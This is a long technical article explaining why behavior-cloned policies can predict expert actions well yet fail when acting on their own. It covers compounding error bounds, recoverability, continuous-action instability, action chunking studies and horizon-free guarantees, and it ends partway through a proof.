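# Why cloning selected expert behavior can fail once the learner acts on its own

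## Behavior cloning and the two ways of measuring it

Behavior cloning teaches a machine a task by training it to predict what an expert did. A person drives a car, searches the web for an answer or repairs a program, and a computer records what the person sees and does at each moment. A model then learns to predict each action from what the person saw. Nobody has to write rules for the task or a formula that scores success. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) credits the method to a 1995 paper by Bain and Sammut and says it usually assumes that the expert's behavior is optimal or close to it. Because of that assumption, people who build such systems choose carefully whose behavior they record and which recordings they keep.

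Most large robot-control systems rely on behavior cloning, and it is a common way to train language-model agents, which issue commands over many steps. Its long-standing weakness is that a clone can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings it wasn't trained on and still do the task badly once it acts on its own.

### The training objective

The expert is the person or model whose behavior the learner copies. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The state is everything the policy receives as input when it chooses an action, such as a camera image for a simple road-following network or the whole history so far for a language-model agent. A demonstration is the recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions on one task. A rollout is a run in which the policy chooses the actions itself, and those actions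 affect the states it encounters next. The horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions in the task.

To clone an expert, one pools the steps of all the demonstrations into $N$ pairs of a state $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$, and then adjusts the learner's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the learner gives the expert's action in the expert's state. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. For numerical actions, such as a steering angle, engineers often minimize the squared distance to the expert's number instead. This is equivalent if the learner's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction.

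The formula counts each pair separately, so it doesn't capture how each action led to the next state. Shuffling all the steps of all the demonstrations would leave the total unchanged.

### Fine-tuning a language model is the same procedure

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) use "behavior cloning" and "supervised fine-tuning" as names for the same method. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser and trained GPT-3 to predict the commands those people issued, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage.

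One can describe such training at two scales. At the smaller scale, each action is a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the loss as the average negative log-probability of the demonstrator's token. At the larger scale, each action is a whole turn, which for an agent means some reasoning and the command that follows from it. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) use this scale in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* to train agents that fix software bugs. Each turn by the expert, a stronger language model, becomes one training example with the full history as its input. They leave the environment's text out of the loss because the learner has to respond to error messages, not write them.

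The two descriptions agree because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a turn $a$ made up of tokens $y_1,\ldots,y_K$,

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid s, y_1,\ldots,y_{k-1}).$$

Training on tokens is therefore the same as training on turns, except for how much weight the average gives to long turns. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces and whose training uses both scales. Each training example is one step of interaction, and the loss is computed over the tokens of the response.

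The horizon depends on whether we count turns or tokens. The bug-fixing runs of Lauffer and colleagues take up to 80 turns. Assuming 200 tokens a turn, an 80-turn run has a horizon of 80 in turns and 16,000 in tokens. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that a one-turn task, when measured in turns, is a single choice with no later choices to affect. *PG-SFT* (2026) argues that the turn is the smallest unit that holds a complete decision. The turn is usually the more convenient unit for questions about acting, because the environment responds only after a turn is finished.

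### Prediction error and rollout success

There are two ways to measure how good a clone is. The first is to set some demonstrations aside, train on the rest, and measure how well the learner predicts the expert's actions in the ones set aside. This is called held-out error. Nakano and colleagues set aside about 4% of their demonstrations for it, or roughly 240. The second is to let the learner do the task and count how often it succeeds. Driving researchers call these open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. Open-loop evaluation is easier, because a closed-loop test can wreck a car or, at the least, require a person to reset the robot after every attempt.

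In symbols, with $d_{\text{expert}}$ for the spread of states that the expert reaches and $d_\pi$ for the spread that the learner reaches,

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{expert}}}\big[\ell(\pi, s)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi) = T\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[C(s)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the learner's disagreement with the expert in a state and $C$ is the cost of being in that state. Even if someone chose the same penalty for both, the averages would still run over different states.

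In most of machine learning, this difference does not arise. When a program reads handwritten postcodes, for example, its reading of one envelope has no effect on the next envelope. The test envelopes and those it will read in use come independently from the same source, so its error on the test set is a fair estimate of its error in use, and a large enough test set makes that estimate as precise as needed.

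When a learned policy acts, it influences the inputs on which it will later have to perform. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that this breaks the assumption that inputs don't depend on the policy, and that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can then grow with the square of the horizon. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes two routes for this influence. An action can change the world, as when steering left puts the car further left, or it can enter the next input directly, if the policy receives its own past actions. Both routes typically apply to a language-model agent, since its commands alter files and its earlier text stays in its history. Low held-out error is thus much weaker evidence about the learner's behavior in situations only the learner reaches than in those the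 expert reaches.

### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevy van. Its main input was a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, and its output was a row of units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) reported both kinds of measurement. The network was trained on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. On new simulated images, it came within two units of the correct turn about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. A program rather than a human expert computed the correct turns for training, and the simulated images already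 placed the van at many positions and angles on the road. Pomerleau warned that learning from a human driver would be harder because the network would need examples of returning to the center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

The warning applied as soon as ALVINN began to learn from a human driver. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of recovering from mistakes. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how software created these examples. From every camera image, it produced 14 more in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. It also changed the steering label for each new image to the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. Pomerleau's later *Efficient Training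 of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* uses only sideways shifts, seven to each side in steps of 25 centimeters. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

Neither paper compares this with a network trained without the altered images. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) makes that comparison for a much later driving network. The model trained without perturbed data tended to veer off, and the perturbed data was critical to preventing this.

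The trick worked because Pomerleau knew where the camera was and could use a simple steering model to calculate the right action for a position the driver had never been in. No such formula exists for a software agent that has spent thirty turns on the wrong file, so an expert has to say what to do from there. This is the idea behind DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right actions for the states the learner reaches.

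### How far apart the two measurements can be

Thirty years of better networks did not close the gap between prediction error and driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how they drive. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives figures from Codevilla's tests of 45 models. Mean squared error had a correlation of only 0.39 with driving success, while mean absolute error and two other measures had correlations above 0.6. Held-out error therefore predicts driving success to some extent, and how well it does so depends on the error measure.

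Recent driving models show the same thing. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested four models that plan turns correctly 86 to 95% of the time when they start from a moment in a human's recorded drive. When they drove by themselves in photorealistic simulators, the same models passed 9 to 68% of turns, even though the passing rule was more lenient. The two tests use different scenes, so some of that drop may have other causes. In a closer comparison, using one model in one simulator, the model's plan inside junctions strayed more than a meter from the human's path on 2 to 3% of frames when the car stood where the human had been, and on 12% when the model drove on from its own positions. Even this comparison slightly overstates how much the model's planning worsens, because a car that is already off the path may need time to get back however well it steers.

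*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares the held-out error of several kinds of policy, trained to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, with their success in 930 attempts on a real robot arm. The kind with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never moved. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always eventually moved, and a policy that keeps still has low error on the idle moments at the start of each recording.

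That ranking may be unreliable because Cowling scored the policies over different numbers of future steps, and because the room was dimmer in the tests than in the recordings, a change the learner did not cause. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among attempts in which the arm started to move, the success rates were 71% and 73%, so held-out error was a decent guide to the part of the task that the demonstrations covered.

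Success can also improve while held-out loss gets worse. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms well past the point where held-out loss began to rise, and success generally kept increasing. This is partly because the loss for these policies measures an internal step of generating an action, not the action itself. But success kept rising even after the error in the actions leveled off. Park and Levine suspect that an overfitted policy drifts less because it stays close to some recorded motion, though they leave a quantitative test to later work.

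### What "selected" can mean

Builders who want a good clone usually select their data, and the word covers three different things.

Choosing people decides whose policy the learner copies. A company that records only its senior engineers is choosing this way, and it records their poor work along with their good work. Choosing whole demonstrations means keeping or dropping each run, usually based on its result. Lauffer and colleagues discard every run whose final patch fails a unit test. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the same approach on a larger scale, using rejection sampling, which generates many runs and keeps those that score well, followed by several rounds of cleaning. A run that is kept may still contain any number of mistakes, as long as its result was good.

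Choosing steps means selecting within a run. ALVINN did this in a simple way. Its training set held 200 images, and each cycle discarded the ten on which the network's error was already lowest, plus five at random to keep the driver's momentary slips from accumulating. In Cowling's experiment, cutting the idle opening from the recordings raised matched policies from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, though held-out error did not reflect the gain. A step can also be kept in the history but left out of the loss, so that the learner has it as context without learning to repeat it.

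All three kinds of selection only take data away. None can supply a state that no demonstrator was ever in.

### Five causes of failure

A cloned policy can have low held-out error and still fail in a rollout for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a larger network can represent a more complicated expert but cannot recover a fact missing from the recordings. With compounding error, an early mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely, so total error grows faster than the number of decisions. With misspecification, the learner's model class does not contain the expert's policy, so some error remains however many demonstrations one collects. With causal confusion, the learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the data without causing it. With hidden information, the expert used facts that the learner cannot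 see. Finally, selecting demonstrations to remove bad behavior may also remove the recoveries and hard cases from which the learner would have learned what to do after a mistake.

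## How small errors grow over a long task

If a clone disagrees with its expert on 1% of recorded steps, we would expect it to take about one wrong action over 100 steps. That action may put the learner in a state the expert never visited, and how much the error matters depends on what the learner does there.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a linear model trained on a person's driving in a racing video game to predict steering angles from screenshots. Its held-out error was close to its training error, so it had not overfitted. It still failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra driving data fixed this. With the same number of labeled examples, the same kind of model drove with almost no failures once a person had labeled the situations that the model itself got into. The model class was therefore good enough for the task, and the earlier failures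 probably came from compounding error.

### The quadratic bound

A 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell gives an upper bound on the damage from these errors. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, so the total over $T$ steps is between 0 and $T$, and suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability, over the states the expert visits, that the learner would choose a different action from the expert.

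Now imagine the expert and the learner starting from the same state, with the same luck in everything that chance decides. As long as the learner picks the expert's actions, the two runs are identical and cost the same. The state in which they first part is still one that the expert reaches, so the measured error rate applies to it. If the error rate at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, the chance that they part at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, and

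$$P(\text{any mistake in } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T\varepsilon .$$

Once the runs have parted, the held-out error tells us nothing about the learner. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every step that is left, which comes to at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon\cdot T \;=\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's own expected cost.

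The upper bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps for each mistake to affect. If the error rate stays the same, doubling the task's length quadruples the bound. For a task of $T$ steps, the bound guarantees an extra cost below a tenth of the maximum only if the error rate is below $0.1/T$, which is 1% for 10 steps and 0.01% for 1,000.

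The proof's upper bound covers the worst case, in which the mistakes come at the very start. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the average mistake comes halfway through and affects only the remaining half of the task, so the bound falls to about $T^2\varepsilon/2$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recall an example from the 2010 paper in which the learner's cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. This learner incurs the maximum cost $T$ with probability $\varepsilon T$ and otherwise incurs the same cost as the expert. When the expert's cost is zero, the learner's cost equals the upper bound, so the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions about the task.

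Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, a measure of how long any one mistake can continue to have consequences, rather than as the literal number of decisions. A driver who makes thousands of steering decisions has a short effective horizon if the effects of each error disappear within a second.

### A sequence in which mistakes persist

Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example from Kääriäinen that quantifies how errors grow. A model predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. In training, it receives the correct previous symbol as input and errs at a rate $\varepsilon$. When it runs by itself, it receives its own previous prediction instead.

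For example, suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, the correct sequence is all 0s, and the model has learned to repeat the previous symbol, with a 1% chance of a slip. On the training data, this is almost as good as always writing 0. On its own, the model writes 0s until it slips, then writes 1s, all of them wrong, until it slips again.

Let $p_t$ be the probability that symbol $t$ is wrong. It is wrong if the previous symbol was wrong and the model repeated it, or if the previous symbol was right and the model slipped:

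$$p_t = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad p_0 = 0 .$$

The solution is $p_t = \tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big)$, and adding it up over the whole sequence gives the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives these values:

| Length $T$ | Mistakes if errors did not feed back ($T\varepsilon$) | Expected mistakes | Ceiling ($T^2\varepsilon$) |
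|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 to 20 symbols multiplies the mistakes by 3.6, close to the factor of four that quadratic growth implies. The growth slows later because the model's error rate, which reaches 43% by symbol 100, can't exceed the 50% of a coin flip. From there, the total rises roughly in proportion to length. At 1,000 symbols, the ceiling on mistakes exceeds the number of symbols, so it is no longer informative. Quadratic growth therefore occurs in the early phase, when most runs are still free of mistakes, and a builder with a low held-out error hopes to stay in that phase.

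### Recoverability

The quadratic bound charges up to $T$ for every mistake, and many mistakes cost far less. Ross and colleagues capture the difference with a quantity $u$, the recoverability of the task. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then letting the expert do everything else. Then $u$ is the smallest number for which

$$Q^*_t(s,a) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s)) \;\le\; u$$

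holds for every action, at every step, in every state the learner can reach. In words, it is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right after it.

On a wide, empty road, $u$ is small. If a bad turn of the wheel puts the car half a meter to the left, the expert steers back within a few steps, and the rest of the drive costs the same as it would have without the error. On a track along a cliff edge, the same turn sends the car over. The expert cannot recover from the fall, so every remaining step costs 1 and $u$ is close to $T$.

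If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon'$ in the states that the *learner* reaches, then

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon' .$$

The proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout. In the next run, the learner controls the first step and the expert controls the rest, then the learner controls the first two steps, and so on until it controls all $T$. Each change gives the learner one more decision, in a state reached through its own earlier actions. The cost stays the same if the learner picks the expert's action and rises by at most $u$ otherwise. Over all $T$ changes, the expected cost rises by at most $uT\varepsilon'$.

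With $u = 2$, an error rate of 5% adds at most a tenth of the maximum cost, however long the task is. With $u$ near $T$, the bound again grows with the square of the task's length, so even a learner that makes few errors in the states it reaches itself has no better guarantee than before.

Held-out error estimates $\varepsilon$, the error rate on the expert's inputs, but $\varepsilon'$, the rate on the clone's own inputs, can be much higher even when the task is forgiving. Kääriäinen's sequence is as forgiving as a task can be. An expert who took over after a wrong symbol would write the right one next, so a mistake would lead to no others and $u = 1$. But the clone doesn't know how to recover. It errs on 1% of the expert's inputs and about 29% of its own, and $1 \times 100 \times 0.287$ gives the 28.7 mistakes in the table. A small $u$ means that recovery is possible, but a clone benefits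 only if it has learned how to recover. DAgger is designed to lower $\varepsilon'$.

### When actions are continuous

The argument so far relies on counting mistakes, which suits a program that chooses among commands. A robot chooses angles, forces and positions, and it almost never reproduces the expert's numbers exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the expert's action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number does. From $n$ noise-free examples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the expert's action, but in the worst case it matches the action exactly with probability zero. Its error rate, measured by counting mistakes, is then 100%, and the resulting ceiling of $T^2$ is too high to be useful.

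We therefore need to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's and how that distance grows. One might hope that small errors fade if the system is stable, as a marble pushed in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, apart from a constant factor. They assume this both for the system left alone and for the system controlled by the expert.

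Even so, they prove that cloning can fail exponentially. There are families of such tasks in which a learner can get its error on the expert's states down to a small $\varepsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations, but in which its error in a rollout is, for at least one member of the family, no less than a constant times

$$\min\{\,1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; \text{a threshold}\,\}.$$

$1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The threshold depends on how sharply the learner's actions may change from one state to the next.

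The result covers what the paper calls simple policies, which use no memory and whose average action varies smoothly with the current state. Any randomness in their actions is the same in every state. A standard network trained on squared error is a simple policy, and so is the expert in the proof. The result holds however the learner arrives at its policy. Methods that are given the cost function, or designed to infer the expert's goals, fail in the same way if they have only the demonstrations to learn from.

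Simchowitz and colleagues note that when actions are discrete, the error grows at most polynomially with the horizon, and cloning with the logarithmic loss can in some settings avoid any dependence on the horizon. Language models choose among a finite set of tokens, so the exponential result does not carry over to them.

### Two systems the demonstrations cannot tell apart

The proof relies on a pair of systems that look identical in the data and need opposite treatment. The state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and the expert wants to keep both at zero. With one choice of the paper's constants, and with $a_p$ for the action on $p$, the coordinate $p$ moves like this:

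$$\text{System A:}\quad p_{t+1} = 1.5\,p_t + 0.75\,q_t + a_p \qquad\qquad \text{System B:}\quad p_{t+1} = -0.875\,p_t + 0.75\,q_t + a_p$$

Both systems are stable when left alone. In system A, a positive $p$ drives $q$ negative, and $q$ then pulls $p$ back, which keeps the system stable despite the factor of 1.5.

When demonstrations start with $p = 0$ and some nonzero $q$, the expert in either system applies $a_p = -0.75\,q$, which cancels the influence of $q$ and keeps $p$ at zero. The recordings are the same for both systems and contain no example of the expert's response to a nonzero $p$. In system A the expert would apply $-1.5\,p$, and in system B $+0.875\,p$.

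A learner that copies the demonstrations will learn $a_p = k\,p - 0.75\,q$, where the data don't determine $k$. Copying the second term removes $q$'s influence on $p$, which used to pull $p$ back. Any error in $p$ is now multiplied at each step by $1.5 + k$ in system A and by $-0.875 + k$ in system B. These factors are always 2.375 apart, so they can't both lie between $-1$ and $1$. Errors therefore grow in at least one of the systems, whatever $k$ the learner picks. The safest compromise gives factors of $1.1875$ and $-1.1875$, which enlarge an error nearly a thousandfold in 40 steps.

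To move $p$ away from zero initially, Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the runs in a different region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that no learner can fit perfectly from finitely many examples. The resulting small error enters $p$, and the feedback then amplifies it.

Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems, but it would not have matched the expert. In simulations of the construction, random actions kept the state closer to zero over a long run than any learned policy did. Performance in rollouts also worsened during training while the validation loss fell, so choosing the model with the lowest validation loss would have meant choosing one of the worst.

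The proof depends on the learner lacking a model of how the system responds. With such a model, the learner could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. A learner with memory can also avoid the growth in error in simple cases, because it can infer which system it is in from how its last action changed the state. Simchowitz and colleagues find other ways to avoid it, such as alternating between two opposite corrections.

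These techniques stop working when the system is unstable without the expert, as a balanced broom is. For such systems, the paper proves that the error grows as $2^T$, up to a fixed limit, for every possible learner, including those with memory, provided the state has enough dimensions. Avoiding this growth requires different data.

### Why spread-out demonstrations help

The ambiguity about $k$ would vanish if the recordings included a few moments with $p$ slightly off zero, because the expert's response would show which system it was controlling. Simchowitz and colleagues use this idea to show that plain behavior cloning suffices if the expert keeps the system stable and its states have a smooth probability density that covers a region in every direction. The rollout error is then at most proportional to the horizon times the error on the data, plus a small term for the edges of the region.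 This works because a smooth learner that fits the expert at a point and at all the points around it must also react to small deviations much as the expert does.

Pomerleau's altered camera images gave ALVINN this kind of spread. It also follows that the tidiest expert can be the worst one to copy.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study an easy way to get such spread. While the expert controls the system, a computer adds random noise to each action before the system executes it, but records the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off course, and the expert's next actions show how to bring it back. For smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning an equal mix of noisy and clean runs limits the rollout error to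 a constant times $T$ times the error on the data.

In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at high noise levels. With the intended actions as labels, more noise helped, up to a point. The method performed as well as those that collect corrections over several rounds, but it didn't require running the learner during data collection. The noise only has to reveal the directions in which errors grow quickly, which are also the directions in which random pushes move the system most. The system must be safe to jostle, which according to the paper may rule out some very dexterous work.

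The hardware between the policy and the world also affects how errors grow. In many robots, the policy outputs a target position and a low-level controller drives the joints toward it. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives a bound on the chance of failure that depends on the validation loss multiplied by an amplification factor determined by the controller's settings. In the simplest case, the variance of the position error is proportional to stiffness divided by damping. Soft, heavily damped settings can therefore perform better in a rollout despite a higher validation loss, as Bronars and colleagues had found in earlier experiments. Seo's analysis assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it describes how a controller handles fresh noise more accurately than how a policy behaves once it has drifted somewhere unfamiliar.

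### Predicting several actions at once

Almost every large robot policy of recent years uses action chunking. The policy receives one observation of the scene, predicts a sequence of perhaps 10 or 20 actions, and executes some or all of them before it receives another. Executing more actions per observation usually raises the success rate at first, even though a robot that goes half a second without new camera input cannot react to anything during that time. Success peaks at an intermediate number of actions and then falls.

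Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that follows from the two-systems example, where the damage came from the learner's mistaken reactions to its own errors. The learner doesn't react during a chunk, so existing errors fade if the system is stable when left alone. Suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step, and each new observation can enlarge a deviation at most fivefold. A chunk of 16 steps then multiplies the deviation by at most $0.9^{16}\times 5$, or about 0.93, so errors no longer build up. Zhang and colleagues prove a careful version of this. If the system is stable and the policy would be stable in some model of it, a long enough chunk keeps the rollout error within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, for any horizon. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

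Experiments tested two predictions of the theory. The first is that chunking helps only when the policy executes the chunk rather than merely predicting it. On Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task, policies were trained on 100 runs of a deterministic expert that saw the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised success, while the length of the predicted sequence mattered much less. The second prediction is that chunking should hurt where errors do not fade by themselves. In a robot arm that tracks target positions, the low-level controller makes errors fade. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking severely hurt performance there.

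### The dispute over why chunking works

In two papers from August 2026, researchers accept that chunking helps but doubt that this is the main reason. Both papers begin with the fact that human demonstrators have memories. A person opening a drawer may pause at the handle to check their grip. A policy that receives only the current image can't distinguish the start of the pause from the end, so at each step it moves with some probability and otherwise waits. A policy that plans 20 steps ahead from an image taken before the pause can reproduce the whole pause.

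Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, separate looking at old images from committing to a sequence. Their delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an image from several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so it does not shorten the horizon. These are some of their success rates, in percent, on two sets of simulated tasks with human demonstrations:

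| Tasks | One action per look | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay does about as well as chunking or better, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. Lazzati and colleagues still think chunking limits compounding error, because both chunking and delay make the policy act on older images, which come from a time when the run had drifted less and so look more like the training data. For smooth deterministic systems, they prove that the worst-case growth falls from $2^T$ for an ordinary policy to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$ when the policy executes chunks of $k$ actions, and that a delay of $k$ steps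 has the same bound. With $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, the bound drops from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$. Both numbers are far too large to predict anything about a real robot, so the proof supports this explanation but doesn't show how much the effect matters.

On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovers only half of the gain from chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect. A chunked policy has learned to predict each action from the current image, from the one before it, and so on, and it uses all of these predictors over a run. Choosing the delay at random at every step also uses them all, but without committing to a sequence of actions. This brings success on Tool Hang to within four points of chunking.

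In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that memory is the main reason policies can do better when they execute several actions per observation. To test this, they wrote a scripted expert for a simulated task of screwing a leg onto a table. The expert used only the current and previous states, which the learner could also see, and policies trained on it did best when they executed one action per observation. The researchers then gave the script human habits such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts at alignment. The best policy now executed several actions per observation, as it did with demonstrations from a real person. Policies that observed too often kept aligning with the leg and never grasped it. Three other tasks showed the same contrast between scripted and human experts.

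They also looked for compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best when it took four actions per observation, as expected if acting in chunks limited its errors. With 200 or more demonstrations, that advantage disappeared. Three rounds of expert corrections on the learner's own failures barely changed the best chunk length for either expert.

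This conflicts with the Tool Hang result of Zhang and colleagues, whose expert had no memory either. Zeng and colleagues suggest that 100 training runs were too few, or that discarding the expert's failed runs, about 30% of the total, made the expert look as though it had a memory. The small dataset is the more convincing explanation because it matches what Zeng and colleagues saw in their own task. The explanation about discarded runs is harder to accept, since a deterministic expert that sees the full state takes the same action in a given state whether or not the run later succeeds. Dataset size may also help explain why Lazzati and colleagues, who had 50 demonstrations per Libero task, found little relation between how much a task's demonstrations depended on memory and how much chunking helped.

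If chunks mostly make up for missing memory, a policy with a longer memory shouldn't need them. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 200 human demonstrations of the table task, giving them 2 to 20 past images as input. The best policy with 2 images executed six actions per look, while the best with 16 or 20 executed one or two. On 1,000 runs of the scripted expert with human habits, the best long-memory policies executed fewer than four actions per look and succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with 2 images. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, increasing the input from 2 images to 8 reduced the best number of actions per look from eight to two and raised the success rate.

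## When cloning does match the expert

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound describes the worst case, and a learner that has fitted whole demonstrations can often do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the same number of demonstrations brings a clone as close to its expert on a 1,000-step task as on a 10-step task. This is the strongest theoretical case that plain cloning is enough.

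### A guarantee without the horizon

The theorem has three main conditions. The learner's model class must contain the expert's policy, a condition called realizability. The learner must train with the logarithmic loss, as language models do. The total cost of a run must stay under a limit $R$ that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Many tasks meet this last condition because a run's total cost is 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, however many steps it takes.

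If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the clone's expected cost minus the expert's. $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can choose from, $|\Pi|$ is its size, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the chance that the demonstrations are unrepresentative enough for the guarantee to fail. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. Real models have continuous parameters and so infinitely many policies, but similar bounds hold for them. For a linear model with $d$ parameters, $d$ roughly takes the place of $\log|\Pi|$.

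A task with 20 possible situations and 4 possible commands in each has $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ is 27.7. With $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about $251/n$, so 2,500 demonstrations guarantee that the clone's failure rate is within about 10 percentage points of the expert's, however long the runs are.

The example assumes that the learner uses the same rule at every step. If it instead had to learn a separate rule for each of 100 steps, $\log|\Pi|$ would be 100 times as large, and the same guarantee would take about 222,000 demonstrations. The number of demonstrations would then depend on the horizon again, through the size of the model class. Almost all modern policies share their parameters across steps, including transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

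When the learner can lose up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. This is still a large improvement on the older analysis, whose bound grew with the square of the horizon.

### Why whole runs escape the quadratic argument

The simplest version of the proof covers a learner that considers only deterministic policies and picks one that reproduces every action in every demonstration. Such a policy exists because the expert's own policy is one of those the learner considers.

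Call a policy bad if, on a fresh run by the expert, it would disagree with the expert at least once with probability greater than $x$. The demonstrations are $n$ independent runs, so a particular bad policy matches all of them with probability at most $(1-x)^n$, which is less than $e^{-nx}$. The chance that any bad policy in the class matches them all is then at most $|\Pi|e^{-nx}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

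$$x = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

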